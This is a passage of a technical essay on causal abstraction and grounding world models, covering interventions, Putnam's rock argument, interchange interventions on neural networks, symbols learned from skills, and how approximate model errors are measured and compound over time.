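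They therefore begin with a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every action in the set either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. In one of their examples, a child places a ball on a sloping track and a sensor measures its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to choose higher starting points, which changes the distribution of heights but not the speed that results from each height. Moving the sensor changes the speed measured for each height but not the distribution of heights. Both actions fit the definition with height as X and speed as Y, so height causes speed. The reverse does not hold, because changing how often each speed occurs without changing which heights go with each speed would require coordinated changes to the child's behavior and the sensor.

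The causal direction can be less intuitive. Suppose an urn contains ten blue and ten red balls, and the elementary actions are to swap a ball for one of the other color, add a red ball, or remove a red ball. A swap preserves the relation "red equals 20 minus blue". Adding or removing a red ball changes this relation but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If we could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would reverse, even though a swap treats both colors alike.

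The dominoes show the same dependence. If the elementary actions are placing barriers, the arrows have to point from left to right. But suppose the robot can't place barriers and can only push a domino other than 1. Each such push breaks two left-to-right rules but only one right-to-left rule. If the robot pushes domino 4, for example, "5 falls" remains true, and the only right-to-left rule that fails is that domino 3 does the same as domino 4. For these five variables, the definition then makes domino 5 the first cause, although the dominoes still fall to the right.

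Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that causal direction at this level can differ from that of the underlying process. Inserting money into a vending machine causes a packet of cigarettes to come out. But persuading some smokers not to buy reduces both the day's sales and the day's takings, while a small price change affects only the takings, so sales cause takings in the daily totals. This is sensible for someone managing the machine, but it means two robots with different skills could disagree about causal direction while both predict every outcome correctly.

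Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition requires at least one action for every variable. Suppose age affects both recovery and the choice of treatment, and doctors can change only the treatment. No action changes anyone's age or how recovery depends on age and treatment. The graph then fails the definition, even though these fixed relations make it useful for predicting the effects of treatment. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also leave open where the distinction between elementary and complex actions comes from. A robot's existing skills are an obvious choice of elementary actions, but the arrows then describe the robot's abilities as well as the dominoes.

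### Whether Cohen escapes the circle

Cohen's test of whether a model is veridical is not circular, because the pairing of each policy with a function F_a doesn't depend on whether F_a agrees with what the policy really does. If the policy for placing a barrier shakes the table and knocks over domino 5, the model is wrong about that policy, whether or not anyone calls the policy an intervention. Of the four requirements, Cohen gives up matching, since a policy doesn't count as a different action merely by having that action's effects.

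Starting from policies also stops a regress that Jørgensen and colleagues find in causal abstraction. Someone has to determine which real actions are interventions on the detailed causal model, and using an even more detailed model to do this raises the same question about that model. Jørgensen and colleagues exempt artificial neural networks, where the program is itself the causal model.

The definition of a surgical intervention is less secure. Unlike Woodward's conditions, it doesn't presuppose causes, but it depends on a set of mechanisms, and a mechanism only has to be invariant under "many" later actions. Someone defending a causal arrow can leave out the actions that break it, or call them changes of mechanism. The claim that domino 4 causes domino 5 to fall can therefore be refuted only if its defender first states which actions should preserve the rule linking the two and which should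 replace it.

Before testing a prediction, the engineer also has to specify the policies, the F_a for each, the starting states, and how outcomes will be measured. A policy defined as "place a barrier without disturbing anything" can never fail, because a run that disturbs something doesn't count. If the policy is instead defined as "run this program until it stops", the engineer can test whether it disturbs the dominoes. Experimental scientists often rely on shared conventions rather than specifying all this, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that these conventions carry over when a language model proposes an experiment and a person carries it out.

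Even with everything specified, a failed prediction doesn't show whether the model or the pairing is wrong. After the table shakes, the engineer could change F_a to include the shaking, or keep F_a and write a gentler policy. Either change is legitimate, but it produces a new claim that needs testing on new runs.

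## What ties a model's states to the world

To test a model, an engineer has to choose the coarse-graining map φ and the policy that each F_a stands for. Cohen notes that modelling isn't finished until someone specifies how the model's states relate to the system's, and that nobody can judge an inference about a variable before then. Grounding fixes this connection by linking model states to physical states, and model actions to policies that an agent can run.

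### Grounding and veridicality

A model might consist of all sixteen lists of four yes-or-no entries and a function that changes the fourth entry to "no". It could describe a row of four dominoes from which a robot removes the last one, or a corridor with four doors in which somebody closes the last one. Until someone specifies φ and the policy, the left side of the commuting condition is undefined, so the model is neither veridical nor wrong. A grounded model can still be wrong, as the two-entry domino model is when the robot moves the middle domino by 10 mm.

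Specifying φ is enough for an engineer to test a model, but an agent that uses the model must also estimate φ(s) from its sensors. If the robot's vision program misjudges each gap one time in twenty, independently of the others, it gets all four gaps right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. In almost a fifth of cases, the robot applies a veridical model to the wrong starting state.

Defining φ(s) as the vision program's output makes φ easier to use, but it makes the model veridical for fewer actions. The micro-state determines the camera image, so this φ is still a function on S, and the robot always has its value. But a sheet of cardboard in front of the camera changes the model state of an untouched row. Two different rows can share a model state while the cardboard hides them and have different model states after the robot removes it, so no F_a is correct for removing the cardboard.

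### The symbol grounding problem

A computer program manipulates symbols according to their shape. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the related question of how those symbols could mean anything to the program itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He compared the program's situation to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese symbols.

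Harnad's solution was to connect some elementary symbols to an ability to pick out what they refer to from sensory input, and to build other symbols from those elementary ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

An agent's method of estimating φ(s) connects its model's states to the world, as sensory categories do for symbols in Harnad's account. Harnad wanted meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, but a model can be veridical without it. An engineer can specify φ for a model on paper, and the commuting condition then either holds or fails. Conversely, a robot could recognise every domino and still be bad at predicting which ones will fall.

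### Putnam's rock

The commuting condition is informative only if something restricts φ. Philosophers met this problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a particular program. The mathematical theory of computation does not answer that question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes a simple account that is the commuting condition with no restriction on φ. On this account, a system implements a computation if some map takes the system's states to the computation's states and the changes in one mirror the changes in the other.

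Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) illustrates the argument with a machine that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from outside constantly changes a rock, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in the same micro-state twice. If φ assigns A to the micro-states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B to those in the other three, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

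Chalmers replies that the transitions must also hold in situations that did not occur. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different, it would have passed through other micro-states, which Putnam's argument doesn't cover. The machine may also have a rule, such as "C leads to D", that it never used during those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to this rule. In Cohen's terms, Putnam's φ satisfies the commuting condition only if S leaves out everything that might have happened but didn't.

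However, Chalmers also shows that adding just a clock and a dial to the rock is enough to overcome this reply. The clock runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, φ assigns the clock's successive states to one run of the machine. If that run never reaches state C, φ assigns the clock's states with the dial at 2 to a run that starts from C, and so on. Every rule of the machine now holds reliably, including those for dial settings that nobody uses.

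An automaton that takes inputs is harder to imitate with a clock, because a clock doesn't respond to inputs. But if the system also records every input, φ can use the record to determine which state the automaton would be in. Chalmers gives the example of two programs, one that outputs zero whatever its input and one that checks whether its input is prime before outputting zero. With a dial and a record of inputs, any system that implements the first program also implements the second.

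The same trick works for a robot whose memory contains a log of its actions. The functions F_a can be anything. For example, the function for removing a domino could add two to the number of dominoes. Suppose φ(s) is the model state reached by starting at some fixed z₀ and applying the function for each logged action in turn. Every new action adds one entry to the log, so the commuting condition holds for every micro-state and action, whatever happens on the table. This condition can't show that the model is wrong, because φ already contains the model's own predictions. The outcome condition can, if ψ is fixed in advance (for example, as the number of dominoes that end up flat), because two rows with the same log can fall differently.

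Chalmers's own solution requires a machine's state to consist of several components, each corresponding to a separate physical region, and the rules to hold for every combination of their values. In the domino model, each entry would then have to depend on its own gap instead of a shared log. Few physical systems meet this requirement for a complex machine.

Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that such accounts still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. This raises a difficulty for the view that having a mind consists in implementing the right automaton. It doesn't undermine prediction, because several models of the same dominoes can be veridical, each with its own φ.

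### Interchange interventions on neural networks

A similar problem arises when researchers try to identify which algorithm a neural network uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

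Researchers test such a proposal with interchange interventions:

1. They choose a base input, in which, say, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't. The correct answer is "no".
2. They choose a source input whose left pair doesn't match.
3. They run the network on the source input and record the part of its internal activity that supposedly encodes the left comparison.
4. They run the network on the base input, but replace that part of its activity with the recorded one.

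If the network uses the proposed algorithm, it should now act as if neither pair matched and answer "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests, run on held-out inputs, in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually train a reversible alignment map, which redescribes the network's activity in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activity. The alignment map and a rule for reading the algorithm's variables from the coordinates together give a coarse-graining map. Researchers train the alignment map to make the network agree with the algorithm, so high accuracy is informative only if the map could have failed.

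Sutter and colleagues prove that it often couldn't. If any reversible map is allowed, then every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Each layer of the network preserves all information about the input.
- Some activity in each layer leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
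- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activity in each layer identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can determine what the algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the map can select activity that leads to the required answer. The network's activity serves the same purpose as the record of inputs in Chalmers's example.

### Results on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on the task with two pairs. Linear maps, which take weighted sums of activities, were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even for untrained networks with random weights.

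They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. For models with random weights, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent at every size. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which these models don't, so flexible maps can be misleading even where the theorem doesn't apply.

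A model with random weights has learned nothing about givers and recipients, so the alignment map must have supplied the computation. In a further experiment, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that the map had partly memorised the names. One of the main experiments tested an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the answer later. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small.

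### Which restrictions on φ are principled

Many researchers allow only linear maps. In the largest language model, such maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, which is not always true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly.

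Even linear maps can connect unrelated parts of a network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. To put invented numbers on their example, let a coordinate n be −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and suppose that the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Now add a neuron g, which is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

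u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (n − g)/√2

Replacing the value of u in a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman, then rotating back, changes n from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses g. Sutter and colleagues report that a standard training method found such spurious links with linear maps in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

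Another approach is to choose the map before the test instead of training it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies a network by removing some of its units, and its map φ keeps only the activity of the remaining units. Such a φ can't be fitted to a favored algorithm, but it would miss a variable that the network encodes in a combination of many units.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map aligns with it, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network. They argue that a good explanation should do more, such as let us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child uses the proposed algorithm to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, the algorithm should still work when arrows replace the faces. The maps that failed on new names don't support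 such predictions.

This restriction is the most useful one for an acting agent, which needs φ for states it hasn't met before. An engineer can apply it by fitting φ and F_a to some rows of dominoes, holding both fixed, and testing the two conditions on rows with different spacings and after different sequences of actions. The engineer should also exclude any φ that works only by calculating the model's predictions, as the one based on the action log does.

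### Symbols from skills

An agent's skills can also determine which states its model needs to distinguish. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) describe each skill by the set of states where it can begin and the set where it can end. A plan to use skill a and then skill b is guaranteed to work only if b can begin in every state where a might end. They prove that, when skills have predictable results, a particular collection of these sets is necessary and sufficient for evaluating plans. Each symbol in the agent's model stands for one set in that collection.

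Suppose a robot on a rail has two skills, with a state that consists of its position and whether it is holding a domino.

| Skill | Where it can start | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the tray | Anywhere | Between 48 and 52 cm, with the gripper as it was |
| Pick up a domino | Between 45 and 55 cm, with an empty gripper | At the same position, holding a domino |

If the robot starts at an unknown position with an empty gripper, driving takes it to somewhere between 48 and 52 cm, which is within the 45 to 55 cm range where it can pick up a domino. Trying to pick one up before driving might fail, and the robot can't pick up two in a row because the first fills the gripper. To work this out, a planner needs symbols such as "near the tray" and "gripper empty", but not the robot's exact position.

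These symbols depend on the robot's skills, just as veridicality depends on the set of actions. If the robot acquires a skill that can start only between 49 and 50 cm, the planner needs a new symbol for that range.

When skills are unreliable, Konidaris and colleagues replace sets of states with probability distributions over states. Suppose worn wheels make the robot equally likely to stop anywhere between 43 and 52 cm. It can then pick up a domino with probability (52 − 45)/(52 − 43), or about 78 per cent.

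In a demonstration of the method, a mobile robot with an arm already had its skills and learned its symbols from its joint angles, its location on a map and three-dimensional measurements of its surroundings. It then used the symbols to plan a task that required moving around and handling objects.

Symbols learned in this way are grounded in both senses, because each one stands for a definite set of states and the robot has learned to recognise that set from its sensors. Nobody has to interpret the symbols for the robot, which is close to what Harnad wanted, although people chose the skills. But the symbols only ensure that the robot can tell whether it can carry out a plan. If it can carry out the same plans on two rows of dominoes, its symbols may not distinguish them, even if one row falls completely and the other doesn't. To predict that difference, the robot needs a symbol for the outcome.

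### Learning variables from actions

An agent may also need variables with numerical values, such as the position of each domino. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables, and the causal relations between them, from observations such as images. Observations alone are generally not enough to identify the variables. If two variables account for everything in the images, so do their sum and difference, and without further assumptions the images can't determine which pair to use. Acting on the system can provide the missing information.

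In a row of three dominoes, let the first stay fixed, and let p and q be the distances of the middle and last dominoes from it, ignoring their thickness. A simple sensor doesn't measure p and q separately but returns two mixtures of them:

o₁ = 2p + q and o₂ = p + q

Suppose a robot hasn't been given these equations. When it moves the middle domino by various amounts, o₁ always changes twice as much as o₂. When it moves the last domino, both readings change equally. From these two patterns, the robot can work out that o₁ − o₂ depends only on the middle domino and 2o₂ − o₁ only on the last. If the readings are 150 and 110, these combinations give 40 and 70, which are the true distances in millimetres.

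The robot has separated the two dominoes into different variables, but it has no measure of how far it moved each one. It therefore can't determine whether 40 is in millimetres or some other unit, or even whether larger numbers mean further to the right. Which domino is the first variable and which is the second is also arbitrary.

The result depends on what the robot can do. Suppose it can't move the middle domino alone, but can move the middle and last dominoes together by the same amount, which changes o₁ and o₂ in the ratio 3 to 2. If it can also move the last domino alone, it separates o₁ − o₂ from 3o₂ − 2o₁. For the same readings, these are 40 and 30, the widths of the two gaps. This robot has learned gaps while the earlier one learned positions, because each treats whatever its actions change separately as a variable.

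Both robots can have veridical models. If r is any reversible function on Z, replacing φ(s) with r(φ(s)) and each F_a(z) with r(F_a(r⁻¹(z))) preserves the commuting condition. The condition therefore can't determine the units of a variable or whether the variables should be positions or gaps. To choose between positions and gaps, a learning method needs an assumption about how actions affect variables.

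Researchers often assume that each action is a surgical intervention on a single variable. In *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning*, Brehmer, de Haan, Lippe and Cohen (2022) use pairs of observations from before and after such interventions. The learner isn't told which variable was targeted, but every variable must sometimes be the target, and the observations must preserve all information about the variables. They prove that under these conditions the learner can recover the variables up to their order and a separate reversible rescaling of each. The rescaling needn't be linear, so a learned variable might be the logarithm of a domino's position.

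*BISCUIT* (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) makes an assumption that suits robots better: at each moment, an action either affects a variable directly or doesn't, as when an arm touches an object or misses it. The method can separate variables if the actions that affect them follow different patterns. Each action may affect several variables, but the method can't separate two objects that the robot always touches together.

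### Discovering a causal model without actions

Researchers can sometimes find a coarse causal model without experiments if they assume more about the detailed one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) considers systems in which many detailed variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors. For example, if each of 100 neurons affects each of another 100, a causal graph of the neurons alone needs 10,000 arrows. If all these effects pass through one factor, a graph that includes the factor needs only 200.

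Causal feature learning groups states by their effect on something a researcher has chosen, whereas this method searches for a whole causal model of the factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that such a model is a uniform transformation of the detailed one, so the two can give matching results for interventions whatever probabilities the background variables have.

To identify the factors from data, Saulus and colleagues also assume that each factor has anchors, meaning some detailed variables that affect only that factor and others that depend only on it. The learner can then recover the factors without knowing in advance which variables are anchors. It recovers them up to simple changes in how it expresses their values, much as it can when it learns from actions. Saulus and colleagues checked the theory on simulated systems with known factors, and also examined the factors their method found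 in a neural network that does arithmetic.

The method suits systems whose working parts researchers can measure, such as the neurons of an artificial network. But a robot with a camera measures pixels, which don't cause one another. The dominoes cause the pixels, so the robot would have to recover the dominoes' positions before it could look for factors among them.

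## Approximate models and how to measure their error

Almost no useful model of a physical system satisfies the commuting condition exactly. When a robot places a barrier, it also shakes the table slightly, and occasionally this widens another gap from 49.99 to 50.01 mm. The two-entry domino model is then wrong about that row, though right about nearly all others. Calling the model non-veridical is correct but doesn't distinguish it from a model that is wrong every time. An engineer also needs to know how large the errors are, how often they occur and how they build up over a long sequence of actions.

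### Approximate abstraction

Measuring error requires a distance d between model states. The error of the model for action a in micro-state s is then

d(φ(T_a(s)), F_a(φ(s)))

and the commuting condition holds exactly when this is zero for every s and a.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines the corresponding error for causal models. For every allowed intervention and every setting of the background variables, it compares the simplified model's prediction with the result of running the detailed model and applying τ. The comparison also needs a map from detailed to simplified background settings, and the definition uses a map that minimizes the largest distance between the two results. If that distance is at most α, the simplified model is a τ-α approximate abstraction. When α is 0, the definition reduces to τ-abstraction.

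The user chooses d, so that a researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give errors in it no weight.

For example, with the heaters whose columns sum to 3 and 4, a mean power of 1 kilowatt produces an average warming of 3 degrees if only the first heater runs and 4 degrees if only the second does. A model that predicts 3.5 degrees per kilowatt of mean power is wrong by at most half a degree, as long as the mean power does not exceed 1 kilowatt.

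No other prediction has a smaller worst-case error. In general, suppose two micro-states share a model state, and an action takes them to model states a distance δ apart. By the triangle inequality, any F_a is wrong by at least δ/2 for one of them. More data cannot reduce this part of the error, because it arises from φ mapping both micro-states to the same model state.

### Separating abstraction from approximation

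An approximate abstraction can sometimes be explained as an exact abstraction combined with an approximation. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law. A physicist first approximates by treating the collisions between particles as frictionless and elastic, and then abstracts by replacing the particles' kinetic energies with a temperature.

Combining exact simplification with approximation always gives an approximate abstraction, but the error bound depends on which comes first. If a modeller starts from an exact abstraction and then changes its equations so that its predictions shift by at most α, the total error is at most α. If the modeller instead changes the detailed model by at most α and then simplifies it exactly, the error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the map τ multiplies the difference between the two detailed results. This factor can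 be large. For example, if τ records only whether a gap is under 50 mm, a difference of 0.02 mm can produce a wrong entry.

The converse is false, because some approximate abstractions split in only one of these ways, and others in neither. The heater example splits in only one. If we change the heaters' weights from [[1, 3], [2, 1]] to [[1.25, 2.75], [2.25, 0.75]], both columns sum to 3.5, and the model that predicts 3.5 degrees per kilowatt is an exact abstraction of the altered heaters. But the original heaters have no exact model in terms of mean power, so there is none for this model to approximate.

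Beckers and colleagues prove that if τ is constructive, one can always alter the detailed model's equations to make the simplified model exact. The theorem does not limit how much the equations change, so the altered model may describe the real system badly.

A constructive τ does not guarantee that an exact simplified model exists, even if τ preserves all the information. In their example, X₁ causes X₂, which causes X₃, and the simplified model has one variable for the pair (X₁, X₃) and another for X₂. In a row of three dominoes, one variable would describe the outer two and the other would describe the middle one. Making the first domino fall affects the middle one, and making the middle one fall affects the last. Each simplified variable would therefore have to cause the other, but their framework does not allow loops.

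### Worst-case and average error

The number α is a worst-case error, so a single strange case can determine it. For example, Beckers and colleagues note that someone could in principle set a room to 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this. They therefore define another version of the error that averages over the detailed ways of carrying out a simplified intervention, using the probability of each, and over the background settings. It then takes the worst simplified intervention. For people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, they also define a version based on the probability that the error is at least some amount β.

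*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) reports that early work on learning abstractions used the maximum error over interventions, while several later methods use the average. The average is easier to estimate because the mean error in a random sample of tests approaches the true mean as the sample grows. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

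The two criteria can favor different models. Suppose a household runs only the first heater on nine days out of ten and only the second on the other, always at a mean power of 1 kilowatt.

| Predicted warming | Error with first heater | Error with second heater | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The prediction of 3 degrees is five times better by average error. But if the household starts running the second heater every day, that prediction is wrong by one degree each time. An average error is reliable only while people or agents act as they did in the tests. An agent that plans with the model may tend to choose the cases where the model is wrong.

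### Allowing for a changed environment

The distribution of the background variables can also change. Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformations require the models to agree for one distribution, while uniform transformations require them to agree for every distribution. Felekis and colleagues propose an intermediate requirement, that the models agree for every distribution within a chosen radius of the one estimated from data. They measure this radius with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For example, adding 0.1 to every value of a variable shifts its distribution by a distance of 0.1.

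The paper's method, DiRoCA, learns τ as a matrix T by alternating between two steps. One step shifts the background samples, within the radius, to maximize the mismatch between the models, and the other adjusts T to reduce that mismatch.

A bound on the resulting error follows from the triangle inequality. For a given intervention, let Z be the mismatch on the original samples, and let r₁ and r₂ be the largest total shifts allowed in the detailed and simplified samples. Shifting the samples adds at most r₁‖T‖ + r₂ to the size of the mismatch, where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. The worst-case squared error is therefore at most the average, over interventions, of

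(‖Z‖ + r₁‖T‖ + r₂)²

So a map that fits the original data well can still be fragile if it magnifies small differences.

Felekis and colleagues tested the method by adding noise to the test data. In simulated linear systems, the version with a radius of zero was slightly more accurate when little of the data was noisy, and the robust version was more accurate when much of it was. The robust version helped most on images of colored digits. With noise in all the test data, the error on those images was about 22,200 for a radius of zero, 215 for the radius calculated from their theory, and 48 for the best radius they tried. On data from battery manufacturing, the corresponding errors were 320, 297 and 268, but the standard deviations were above 140, so the advantage is uncertain.

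In a simulated lung cancer task, some interventions were deliberately matched to the wrong counterparts. The prescribed radius then gave an error of 459, compared with 306 for no robustness, and the best radius did about as well as no robustness. The best radius is known only after the tests, so someone preparing for an unfamiliar change could not rely on choosing it.

DiRoCA is limited to linear maps and requires the causal graphs and the matching of interventions to be known. It takes the worst case over background distributions but averages over interventions, so its guarantee does not protect an agent that begins to rely on an intervention that had little weight in the average.

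### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can test whether a measure of error is trustworthy by applying it to models they already know to be right or wrong. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose and compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems. One system is a gas of 128 particles, simplified to the ideal gas law. Another is a population of individual predators and prey, simplified to two equations for their numbers. A third is the MOS 6502 processor, simulated at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. The wrong models include a gas law with an incorrect exponent and a processor with one bit stuck at 0.

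Their own measure is the causal abstraction error (CAE). One version works as follows:

1. Choose some simplified variables at random and pick values for them.
2. Choose at random a detailed setting that corresponds to those values.
3. Run both models, simplify the detailed result and measure its distance from the prediction.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average.

Some runs also add noise to detailed variables that the simplified model leaves out. If omitting them is justified, the noise should make no difference. Another version of the CAE starts from detailed settings and then finds the corresponding simplified ones.

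Méloux and colleagues also designed six controlled failures, which are small models with errors that ordinary observation would miss.

| Failure | Why observation misses it |
|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the number of prey | It has no effect until someone changes it |
| Two omitted switches can turn on the output | They do so only when their settings differ |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong equation | A later equation compensates for the error |
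| The model says that x affects y through m, but x affects m and y separately | m and y still vary together |
| The model uses the wrong threshold | It matters only for a value that the system never reaches by itself |
| The model says that x affects m and y separately, but x affects y through m | m and y still vary together |

In the fourth failure, the true equations are m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, and the model replaces the equation for y with y = 1.5m + 0.5. When x is 1, both give y = 5. If someone then sets m to 0 while x stays at 1, the true value of y is still 5, but the model predicts 0.5.

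The CAE detected all six failures. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected two, and the CAE without the noise test missed the first two in the table. This supports testing omitted variables, but the evidence is limited because most of the ten larger systems have no omitted variables to test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the logic circuit has any. In the threshold example, the noise test made the failure harder to detect because the noise sometimes raised the valid model's error too.

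For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish valid models from broken ones. The gas needed more because its measurements varied more. Rare errors require more tests. If a model is wrong in a fraction p of cases, n independent random tests all miss the error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding it with 95 per cent probability therefore takes about 3/p tests when p is small. Thirty tests would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing an error that occurs in one case in a hundred.

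Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern with neural networks that rank the numbers in a list. Their broken model was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of tests required grew in proportion to the list's length, and network size made little difference.

They also prove that when one simplified model is built on another, the combined error is at most the sum of the two errors. Here they measure error as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a gate-level model of a processor has an error of 0.01 relative to the transistors, and an instruction-level model has an error of 0.02 relative to the gates. The instruction-level model then has an error of at most 0.03 relative to the transistors, provided that the tests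 at each level use matching distributions of interventions. The factor k from the earlier result is unnecessary here because applying the same simplifying map to two distributions never increases the total variation between them.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the CAE assesses a given τ and cannot rule out one designed to pass. All their simplified models are deterministic, and other researchers could dispute their choice of systems and broken versions. The method also assumes that a tester can set the detailed variables freely. This is easy in a simulation, but an engineer with a real table of dominoes can only run the robot's policies and measure the results.

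### How errors grow over time

A model with a small error for each action can still be unreliable for long plans. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, the probability that a prediction contains no error falls to about half after 69 steps and to about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

The error rate per step isn't enough to determine how many long predictions will be correct, because errors may not be independent. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1 per cent per step and makes 100 errors over 100 runs of 100 steps each. If all the errors occur in one run, 99 per cent of the predictions are free of error, but if no run contains more than one error, every prediction contains exactly one.

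When errors have sizes, their growth depends on how the model treats small differences. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and F_a can increase the distance between two model states by a factor of at most L. If the error after n steps is eₙ, then

eₙ₊₁ ≤ Leₙ + ε

because the model carries the old error forward and adds a new one. Starting from no error, this gives eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

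For example, suppose ε is 0.1 mm and n is 100. If L = 1, the error is at most 10 mm. If L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 mm, however long the plan is. If L = 1.1, the bound is almost 14 metres, which is too large to be useful for dominoes on a table.

### From transition errors to value errors

For an agent that maximises reward, we can translate errors in a model's transition probabilities into errors in the value the model predicts for a policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ be the discount factor, so that a policy's value is at most 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the model predicts rewards exactly, and its probabilities for the next model state are wrong by at most ε in total variation.

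Let D be the largest difference between the real and predicted values of a policy that depends only on the model state. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The immediate rewards agree, so the difference comes entirely from the next state, in two ways:

- The model's value for the next state may be wrong, by at most D.
- The model may give the next states the wrong probabilities. Predicted values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the expected value by at most ε/(1 − γ).

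Therefore

D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ)

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, out of a possible 100. An error of one part in a thousand per step can thus become an error of almost a tenth of the largest possible value. The effect depends strongly on how far ahead the agent looks:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Bound on the error |
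|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |

In the last row, the bound is almost useless, because it allows nearly any value.

The actual error can be close to the bound. For example, a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step until its arm jams permanently, which happens with probability 0.001 after each step. The model omits jams, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it predicts a value of 100. The real value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999V, which gives about 91. The error is therefore about 9, compared with a bound of 9.9.

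Errors that the robot can recover from do much less harm. If someone repaired the arm after one lost step, the same error in the probabilities would cause a loss of only about 0.1. The total variation is 0.001 in both cases, so an engineer should also find out which transitions the model gets wrong.

### Errors that stay bounded for all time

The value bound is finite because discounting reduces the weight of the distant future. In the 2000s, Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed approximate bisimulation for continuous systems, with an error bound that holds for all time without discounting.

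Approximate bisimulation uses a relation instead of a map φ, so one state can match several model states. The relation is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if it meets two conditions. Matched states must have outputs within ε of each other, and whenever either system takes a step from a pair of matched states, the other must be able to take a step that leads to a matched pair. By induction, if two systems start in matched states, each can respond to any sequence of steps by the other so that their outputs stay within ε.

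A leaky tank shows how this works. Each minute, the tank loses half its water and gains one litre, so its contents x become 0.5x + 1. The model does the same calculation and rounds the result to the nearest 0.1 litre, which adds an error of up to 0.05. Match an amount of water with a model value if they differ by at most 0.1 litre. After one more minute, they differ by at most

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1

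so they still match. The model makes a new rounding error every minute, but its prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1 litre.

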